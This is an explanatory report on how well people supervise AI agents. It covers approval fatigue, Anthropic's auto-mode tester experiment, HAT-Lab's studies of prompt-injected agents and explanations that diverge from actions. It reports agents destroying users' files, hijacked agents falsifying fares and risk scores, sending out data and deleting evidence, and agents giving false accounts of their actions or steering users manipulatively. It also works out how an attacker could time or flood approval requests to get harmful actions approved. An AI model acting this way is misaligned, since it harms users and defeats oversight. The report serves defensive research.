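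In a field experiment, *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more often when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which people usually click through during installation. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made them less likely to accept. The users seem to have brought a habit from other software. Indifference to privacy does not explain the result, because they had gone out of their way to protect theirs.

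Users will bring that habit to a new agent too. An approval request with a short text, a grey button and a blue button looks like thousands of earlier dialog boxes in which clicking the blue button was right, so users can easily approve even the first request without reading it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, although security experts commonly believed that users ignored nearly all warnings. When the warning was about a site's encryption certificate, users clicked through a third of the time in Firefox but 70.2% of the time in Chrome.

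That last difference is useful because the danger was much the same in both browsers. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design strongly affects what people do. One possible reason they gave for the difference is that Firefox, by default, remembered a site the user had chosen to trust, so its users saw the same warning less often. Claude Code's saved approval rules apply the same idea to tool calls.

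### When skipping the check is rational

Skipping a check can be a sensible decision for the person who makes it, though the explanations so far treat it as a lapse. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users are often right to ignore security advice, because following it takes more time than avoiding the harm is worth to them.

The invoice example shows how this works. A check is worth making when

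p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a request is harmful, d is the chance that the check reveals it, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the check. All the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent and that a check catches nine frauds in ten. The loss is 48,000 euros. Each check takes two minutes of the clerk's time, which costs one euro.

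For the company, each check saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.9 × 48,000 = 4.32 euros and costs one euro, so the clerk should check every payment.

The clerk, however, does not lose 48,000 euros. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment means an unpleasant week that the clerk would pay 500 euros to avoid. Each check is then worth 0.0001 × 0.9 × 500 = 0.045 euros to the clerk, less than a twentieth of what the two minutes are worth. Checking all forty requests a day takes 80 minutes, and if the clerk's manager counts finished invoices, the clerk has to work late to make up the time.

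Experience will not correct the clerk's view either. If one in 10,000 cases is fraudulent, a clerk who carefully checks 1,000 still has a 90% chance of finding no fraud, and so cannot tell this risk from no risk at all.

The calculation changes if the clerk can tell which requests are more dangerous. Suppose that one payment in a hundred goes to a new account, and that all the frauds are among these. The risk for a new account is then one in a hundred, and a check is worth 4.50 euros even to the clerk. Checking only new accounts takes less than a minute a day on average and catches as many frauds as checking every payment. This approach would fail if an attacker could make a new account look like an old one.

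Attackers can also raise c. Someone who repeatedly sends login prompts until the victim accepts one makes refusing more of a burden. An agent that keeps making requests has the same effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

### From cockpits and browsers to agents

The experiments cover several decades and very different tasks, and experts did badly in many of them, so people who approve an agent's actions very likely have the same problem. The percentages from the experiments may not apply to them, because their situation differs in ways that affect how often the problem occurs.

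Checking was easy in the flight simulator because the students only had to glance at a gauge they knew was accurate. The clerk has to open another system, and people will probably check less when it takes more effort.

Looking harder at the screen also helps less when checking an agent's actions than in a visual search. A person looking for a T among Ls will find it if they look long enough, but a wrong account number looks just like a right one.

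In these experiments, the researchers scheduled the machines' failures without regard to who was watching. An attacker, by contrast, can wait until the end of the quarter, when the clerk is busiest, or choose a supplier whose invoices have never caused trouble. This is another reason not to judge a payment by the assistant's record.

Browser warnings are probably the case least similar to approval requests. A malware warning appears because the browser has found something specific, and the user usually loses little by leaving the site. An approval request normally appears because of the type of action, and refusing it stops work the user asked for. Most such requests are closer to Böhme and Köpsell's consent dialog. The better results from browsers are a reasonable guide only for requests that appear rarely and for a stated reason, such as a payment to an account the company has never used.

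An approver can have more time to check than people in the simulator did. There, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and anyone who had not reacted by then had missed the event. The clerk can phone the supplier before answering an agent's request, if the employer accepts the delay.

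## How well do people catch a harmful request among many harmless ones?

People who approve a coding agent's actions seem to miss far more than the radiologists and baggage searchers did. The main evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), in which Anthropic explains a change to its coding agent.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and answered approval requests as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

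Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic compared them with the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same commands, a catch rate of 89%. (The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that an approver or an automated reviewer blocks.)

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

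| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the harmful commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If testers and auto mode had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 harmful commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

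The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than tracking one person's fatigue. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request more often, which would account for part of the drop. Still, research on habituation would predict a decline.

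Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such a low catch rate. People missed about 30% of rare targets in the visual search experiments, while the testers here missed 86%. Searching was the whole task in those experiments, but these testers had code to write and the requests interrupted them, so many probably never read the command.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so L, the loss in the earlier calculation if a harmful request goes through, was close to zero for them. A tester who realised this had good reason to click "approve" and get on with the paid work. Developers working on their own company's database have more to lose and may well catch more than 13.6%.

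Other features of the design probably made the command easier to catch than a real attack would be. The command was clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to choose one that looked like a normal part of the task. The testers also knew that somebody was judging their work.

Anthropic had an interest in a low human score because it makes both the agent and the automated reviewer, and it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which makes the result more credible, but the announcement omits the commands and how often the testers refused harmless requests. The refusal rate matters because a person who refused every request would catch 100% of the harmful ones.

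The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

Independent researchers should repeat the experiment on approvers too, ideally with people working on their own projects. The exact figure could easily change, but the gap is less likely to disappear, since the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. However, this compares auto mode with the average tester. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

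People can do much better when there are few requests and many of them are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. Inattention hardly explains some of the misses, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was overreach but looked helpful. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's testers, but someone who answers 18 requests, more than a third of them bad, has the time and a reason to read each one.

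### What a 97% approval rate proves

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic's August announcement. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93%. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are approving requests without reading them, though they may be. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect approver, who refuses only that request, approves 99.9%, while someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Both rates are above 97%, and a company couldn't tell the two people apart from a month of approval statistics. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users would also approve more if the agent had started making better proposals.

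Most requests are probably harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer.

The 3% of requests that users refuse don't prove that users are vigilant either. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users refuse 30 requests for each harmful one they receive, so most refusals must have other reasons, such as the user disliking the agent's approach.

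Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible, since plans come up less often and describe the work in words. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer might reject a safe one because it uses the wrong database. Still, the contrast shows that Claude Code's users do not habitually approve whatever appears on the screen.

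The 97% also excludes every action for which the software never requested approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a program such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command, because those programs will run whatever code the agent gives them. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

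Experienced users are more likely to let the agent run with full automatic approval. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Interrupting can stop an agent that is straying from its task, but it comes too late to save a file the agent has already deleted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that this method needs users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent strays.

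### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to users' files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. In 158 of the 290 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or destroying personal documents. The rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

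Failures in human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; a few reports involved both. The most common human failure was therefore turning the requests off, which Anthropic's experiment did not test. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection to clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

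When the request gave too little information to judge the action, closer attention might not have helped. For example, a command to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the approver sees only the script's name.

The reports can't be used to calculate how often people catch harmful commands, because nobody writes about the ones an approver refused. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a lost scratch file. But the reports do show that a bad approval can cause serious harm, since 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved files or secrets that the user could not get back. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but only after the command had run.

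### Why practitioners approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle approval requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
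- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low, because people were describing their own behaviour. The same caution applies to the 47.7% figure.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the decline. One practitioner was concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

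Many practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it only works if they read enough of every request to notice the dangerous ones. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out both for the type of action it requested and for being unexpected.

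Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which was not significantly different from the rate among the others. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully before approving them.

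Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve freely run into more problems and so have more to report, since knowing about problems is unlikely to make people careless.

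Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved more freely than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This suggests that high stakes may not make people read requests carefully, although the survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If an agent used past approvals to learn which actions to run without asking, some of those approvals would have come from people who had stopped reading the requests.

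### One harmful request in a thousand

Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. If a developer answers 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful request turns up every five days on average. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, since nobody has published a reliable figure.

If the developer catches 13.6% of them, the number that get through each day is

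200 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.173

or about one every six days. Over a year of 250 working days, the developer would see 50 harmful requests, refuse seven and approve 43.

Suppose this developer also refuses 3% of all requests, as Claude Code's users do. That is 1,500 refusals a year, of which only seven stop something harmful. A manager who looked at the totals would think the developer was judging requests carefully.

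The result depends on both assumptions:

| Catch rate | Days between harmful approvals, if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 5.3 | 53 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 5.8 | 58 |
| 27.2% (twice as good as the testers) | 6.9 | 69 |
| 89% (auto mode) | 45 | 455 |

Making people twice as good at catching harmful requests would add about one day between failures. Halving the number of harmful actions the agent proposes would double the interval to nearly 12 days. When people miss most harmful requests, even a large improvement in vigilance leaves most of the harm in place. The right-hand column may also overestimate how well people perform, since it ignores the effect of rarity.

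### What an attacker gains by waiting

The example spreads harmful requests evenly over the day, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose when to make one. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more requests. For an attacker who needs just one approval, waiting raises the chance of success by only 12 percentage points.

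Waiting until later in the session helps an attacker much more when the attack needs several approvals in a row. If each answer were independent, an approver would allow five harmful requests in a row 39% of the time (0.83⁵) early in the session and 77% of the time (0.95⁵) later. Early on, the approver would allow an average of about five harmful requests before refusing one, compared with 19 later. Real answers are not independent, because one odd request might put a person on guard for the next, and somebody who has stopped reading will approve all five.

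The attacker doesn't have to wait long for the fiftieth request, which arrives after two hours if 200 requests are spread over an eight-hour day. If the developer works in one long session, three-quarters of the day's requests come after that point, and the average catch rate is closer to 8% than to 13.6%. An attacker who controls the agent could reach that point sooner by having it ask for a series of harmless approvals first, a version of the flooding that OWASP describes in T10.

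Anthropic has not reported whether the catch rate recovers after a break or in a new session. If it does, an employer could remove much of the advantage an attacker gains by waiting if it limited how many requests a person answers in one sitting. The attacker would still get about five in six dangerous requests past a fresh approver.

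## Do users notice when an agent they trust has been turned against them?

Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command on the screen. A hijacked agent can also cause harm by giving its user a false answer to act on, as in OWASP's entry T15. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception.

Researchers built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace with a working email program, job applicants' CVs and a complete code repository, to measure how often people notice that an agent has been turned against them. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and kept 303 of 329 after checking the quality of their work. About half of the 303 used AI every day, and 39% had IT or technical jobs. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent's help, and every task contained an attack. The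 three tasks took about 40 minutes in all.

| Task | What the attack corrupts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | What the agent reads | A letter contains an odd foreign spelling |
| Choose the best job candidate | What the agent reads | One candidate ranks too high |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | What the agent reads | The patient's risk score is far too high |
| Assess an applicant's code | What the agent reads | The assessment is wrong |
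| Answer a question from web sources | What the agent reads | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
| Add a software library | Memory | The agent recommends a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Memory | Health details end up in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Memory | The agent sends out personal data and deletes the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Tools | A competitor's fare is too high |

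### One task from start to finish

In the transport task, the participant asks the agent for the best way to make a trip. The agent uses tools to look up fares with two ride services, QuickRide and MetroHail. Each tool has a written description of how to use it, which the model reads, and the attacker has planted an instruction in QuickRide's description to add ten dollars to MetroHail's fare. The agent follows it and presents a comparison that favours QuickRide, which the attacker hopes the participant will book.

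An approval step would not help here, because the false figure is MetroHail's fare and the participant would be approving a ride with another service. The request could show that ride's service, route and fare correctly. To discover the fraud, the participant would have to look up MetroHail's fare separately.

In the medical task, hidden text in the questionnaire makes the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who is not severely depressed. The agent does not need to take any action that would require approval. If a doctor changed the treatment because of that report, the decision would be the doctor's own.

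### Noticing an attack and identifying it

A questionnaire on each task asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as perceiving the attack, and counted participants as identifying it only if they also described correctly how it worked. Among those who saw only a general notice about risks at the start of the session, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it.

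Perceiving matters more for safety, because a clerk who finds an account number odd and calls the supplier will stop the fraud without knowing anything about prompt injection. But the 8.6% may be too high. Every task contained an attack, so there is no way to tell how many people would have reported something unusual about an agent that was working properly. The figures also count what participants reported rather than what they did, and someone could notice the odd fare and book the ride anyway.

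These figures look like shares of task attempts, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. 47 of 549 attempts is 8.6%, but no whole number of the 183 people in this group gives that percentage. Across all the warning conditions, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once, which is still poor but well above 8.6%.

The questionnaire also revealed the attacks. The one for the cover-letter task ended by telling participants that hidden content had altered a letter and asking how severe they thought such a problem was. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants knew that the study involved attacks before they answered questions about their second task. This probably made them more suspicious, so unsuspecting users may notice attacks less often than the participants did.

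It also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Participants rated the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Li and colleagues conclude that people know which tasks are risky and fail to act on that knowledge. But if the rating came from the question that revealed the attack, it shows only how people judged the risk after learning of the attack.

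### Whether expertise helps

IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice). In the library task, none of them noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. In the code assessment, the rates were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but trust the process behind it.

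The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages for the library task are consistent with none of 22 professionals and three of 37 others, a difference that can easily arise by chance. The overall comparison is also uneven. The researchers gave the two programming tasks and the medical task to people with relevant backgrounds, so the professionals faced a different mix of attacks, and many of the "others" in the programming tasks could probably program.

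*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are also rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Programming skill probably helps people find a fault in the code itself, but it may be less useful when the code works as intended and the danger is in the package the agent recommends.

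### Delegation and phishing

People have some reason to ask whether a phishing email is safe, because it arrives uninvited. When they have given an agent a job, however, they are waiting for the result, and Li and colleagues write that their question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The attacker also no longer has to persuade them directly, because the false information comes from an assistant they chose to use.

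The study had no phishing group for comparison, so this is an argument rather than a finding. Another reason to take it seriously is that inattention protects people from phishing but not from a compromised agent. An employee too busy to open an email cannot fall for it, whereas an agent's work goes ahead unless the user objects, and a busy user accepts whatever comes back.

From what participants wrote, Li and colleagues derive six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss attacks:

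- Task-focused tunnelling. People concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for security.
- Partial verification. They check the first few results and trust the rest if those are right.
- Utility override. The agent is so useful that they accept the risk.
- Transparency preference. They see a security warning as a sign of a well-made system and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence. They assume that an agent that performs well is also safe.
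- Vigilance degradation. Good experiences make them check less over time.

Most of these patterns are familiar from research on automation bias and complacency. The preference for transparency is the most surprising, and it matters to anyone who designs warnings. Li and colleagues also argue that the patterns reinforce each other, with people checking a useful agent less and eventually handing over their judgment altogether. They support this with quotations from participants, but they don't report how many people showed each pattern, and a single 40-minute session cannot show a habit developing over months.

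They are more hopeful about what they call a "security mindset". Participants who said they had relied on their own judgment noticed 19.6% of attacks, which implies a rate of about 11% for everyone else. Those who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24%, compared with 7% for those who did not. But participants gave these answers after the task. Noticing something wrong would itself make a person rate the output as inconsistent, so noticing may have caused the answers rather than the reverse.

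People can also avoid harm without noticing what threatened them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how 22 people handled dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants did half of the 16 tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the rest. When they supervised the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the tasks and less often in two. Yet they said they noticed no dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

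These users did better mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They noticed less because they looked only at the item or tab the agent had chosen. This kind of supervision would catch an agent that visibly misbehaves, but it would not help in the transport comparison, where the agent's behaviour looks normal throughout.

### What warnings achieved

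HAT-Lab compared three warnings. One group saw the general notice at the start, another saw a small reminder beside every response, and a third had to acknowledge a dialog that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Participants perceived 8.6% of attacks with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the dialog. The share who could identify the attack appears to have risen from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the dialog, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

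Even with the dialog, people reported nothing unusual in three out of four cases. The dialog also had an advantage it would lack in practice, because it appeared when there really was an attack. A real system would have to detect the attack first and would sometimes raise false alarms.

The benefit varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Perceived with opening notice | Perceived with interrupting dialog |
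|---|---|---|
| Web research | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A reader can spot a strange spelling in a letter within seconds, but checking a fare means consulting another source, and in the email task the agent has deleted the evidence. About 20 people did each task with the dialog, so 15% is only three people. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 2,784 people worked on data labels that an AI system had suggested. They were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

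The comparison between warnings is also open to doubt. The paper reports that random assignment produced three groups of about 100, but its results cover groups of 183, 60 and 60. It doesn't explain the change, so it is hard to be sure that the groups were otherwise alike.

Warnings also had an unwelcome side effect, because people who saw the reminder or the dialog but missed the attack often trusted agents more afterward. With the dialog, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who perceived it (3.96). Li and colleagues take the high ratings as evidence that users welcome useful interruptions, but the higher ratings came from users the dialog had failed to protect.

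When asked which protections they wanted, 61% of participants chose real-time warnings and only 32% chose keeping data and permissions separate between applications. Separation would have prevented the leak of health details into the flight booking even if no one was paying attention.

### What the logs contain afterwards

When the clerk types the attacker's account number into the bank's website, the bank records a valid login and a payment by someone authorized to make it. PointGuard AI calls the agent an "untraceable bad influence", because the person performs "the final, audited action". SecureFlag makes the same point about approvals, where the log records that the user agreed. An investigator with only these records would suspect the clerk of carelessness or dishonesty.

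To uncover the agent's part, the investigator needs to know what the model received as well as what it produced. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what the companies that develop and run agents should keep:

- the user's requests and the developer's standing instructions
- outside content that the agent read, such as web pages and emails
- the model's written reasoning, its answers and its tool calls
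- the version of each tool, the instructions the agent received for using it, and what it returned
- the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart
- times, session identifiers and the versions of the model and the surrounding software.

An investigator would find the attack in the invoice case by reading the attachment. In the transport task, the conversation would contain no sign of the attack, so the investigator would need the tool's description as it stood on that day. The model's written reasoning may provide a lead, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

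A record of what the person did is just as important. HAT-Lab logged what participants did on screen, and when, alongside the agent's internal activity. A company that did the same could see whether the clerk opened the invoice before paying, and for how long. It would also need to connect the agent's session with a payment made in a different system. One simple method would be to record in the payment file where the account number came from.

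These logs have to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. In HAT-Lab's email task, the hijacked agent deletes both the attacker's message and its own reply, so the mailbox looks normal afterwards. Sometimes an attack needs no action from the user. A malicious email could extract confidential data this way through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. In such cases there is no approval to examine, so the logs of what the assistant read and sent are the main evidence.

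Complete logs contain a lot of private information, so companies have good reason to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to store nothing. They recommend keeping logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when agents help with financial decisions. If the real supplier first asks about the missing payment after six weeks, a 30-day log will already be gone.

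### Learning by being deceived

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can encounter attacks safely and learn from them. Their main evidence is that, in the groups with the reminder or the dialog, over 90% of participants who perceived an attack said they would be more cautious in future.

That figure leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who most need the training. It also comes from a leading question. Participants answered it at the end of a study that had just told them about hidden attacks, when most people would say yes.

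HAT-Lab's own data give a reason to doubt such answers. Before the tasks, 76% of participants said they often or always double-checked AI output. This group perceived 8.26% of attacks, and those who said they checked less often perceived 8.22%. If stated caution made no difference on the same day, a promise of future caution is weak evidence of what people will do in a month. Past experience was a slightly better guide. People who had encountered or heard of problems with AI, or were unsure whether they had, perceived 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for everyone else.

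Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants two rounds of three tasks and showed them after the first round which of their solutions had failed. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better aimed at the task's requirements. No participants went without this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

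The effect of a single bad experience may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that one simulated attack may not keep staff alert through weeks of correct payments.

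Companies have run the same kind of training against phishing for years. They send employees a fake phishing email and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months and ten different emails. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Training reduced the average failure rate by 2%. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1 or 2% of recipients clicked on some emails, while about 30% clicked on others.

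More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues also discuss, found that trained employees did worse than untrained ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports that across the research, later click rates variously fell, stayed the same or rose.

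Training with simulated agent attacks could reach more people than phishing tests do. A typical phishing test catches about 10% of employees, so the other 90% never see the lesson. Judging by HAT-Lab's results, a simulated agent attack would catch nearly everybody. But people would still have to pay attention to the lesson and get better at checking for attacks they had not seen before.

Nobody has yet published a trial that trains people in this way and then tests them on a different agent attack weeks later. One model from phishing research is a field experiment by Jensen, Durcikova and Wright, listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), that tracked the intentions and behaviour of 138 university members over 11 weeks. Reanalysing HAT-Lab's published data would be an easier start. If participants filled in each questionnaire straight after its task, they had already learned of two attacks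 when they began the third, and comparing the first and third tasks would show whether that made them better at noticing.

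## Can an agent's explanation win consent to a harmful action?

Most HAT-Lab participants never noticed that anything was wrong. But suppose the clerk notices that the account number on the payment request looks unfamiliar and asks the assistant about it. The assistant, which is following the instructions hidden in the invoice, could give a false account of what the payment does, give a true account that leaves out the important part, or explain very little and press the clerk to approve quickly.

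### Falsehood, omission and pressure

The simplest lie an agent can tell a clerk who approves payments is that the money is going to the supplier's usual account. This lie is also the easiest to expose, because the clerk can compare the account number with the supplier record, provided the approval screen takes the number from the payment itself. A lie is harder to catch when the approver can't read the action it describes. A developer who sees a long shell command with the note "clears temporary files" may have no quick way to tell that it deletes other files too. Lies about the outside world are even harder to catch. If the agent says the supplier has changed banks, nothing on the clerk's screen contradicts it.

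When an explanation misleads by omission, it contains no false statement for the clerk to catch. "Payment of 48,000 euros for an invoice due on Friday; the amount matches the purchase order" can be entirely accurate and still not mention that the account is new. This can happen without an attacker, because every short summary leaves things out and a model may not treat the origin of an account number as important.

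Pressure makes a clerk less willing to check an AI assistant's claims. If the assistant warns that deliveries will stop at noon, taking the time to call the supplier seems riskier. If it claims that the finance director has already agreed, checking seems like somebody else's job. After a year of friendly help, the clerk may also feel awkward about doubting the assistant.

### How an explanation comes apart from the action

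OWASP's term "fake explainability" covers both false statements and omissions in an agent's explanation. Both are possible because the explanation and the tool call are separate outputs, and normally nothing checks that they agree. The payment software uses only the call's arguments, so the assistant can write "usual account" beside any account number and the bank will still send the money to that account.

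Hidden instructions or a forged notice can shape an agent's explanation, and a model can also give a reason afterwards that played no part in its decision. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that deployed agents had given false accounts of their own actions.

People are not good at recognising an explanation that was made up afterwards. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw the reasoning trace, the text the answering model generated on its way to the answer. Others saw an argument that a different model wrote later to support the answer.

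Participants found the later argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though the model that wrote the argument had no part in the answer. The trace is not a reliable record either, and Palod and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies appear to show users only summaries of it.

### Agents with a hidden goal

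In a randomised experiment, researchers had 233 people talk with one of three versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each conversation was about either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered four options, one good and three harmful. The neutral version tried to help the user. The two manipulative versions had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. Participants rated all the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

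In the purchase scenarios, the odds that a participant would rate the harmful option above the good one were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral agent, and 7.96 times as high when the manipulative agent had the list of tactics. For the emotional problems, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high.

Odds ratios look larger than the changes in probability behind them. If 10% of people had preferred the harmful option after talking to the neutral agent, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 37%, and one of 7.96 to about 47%. (The 10% is only an illustration.)

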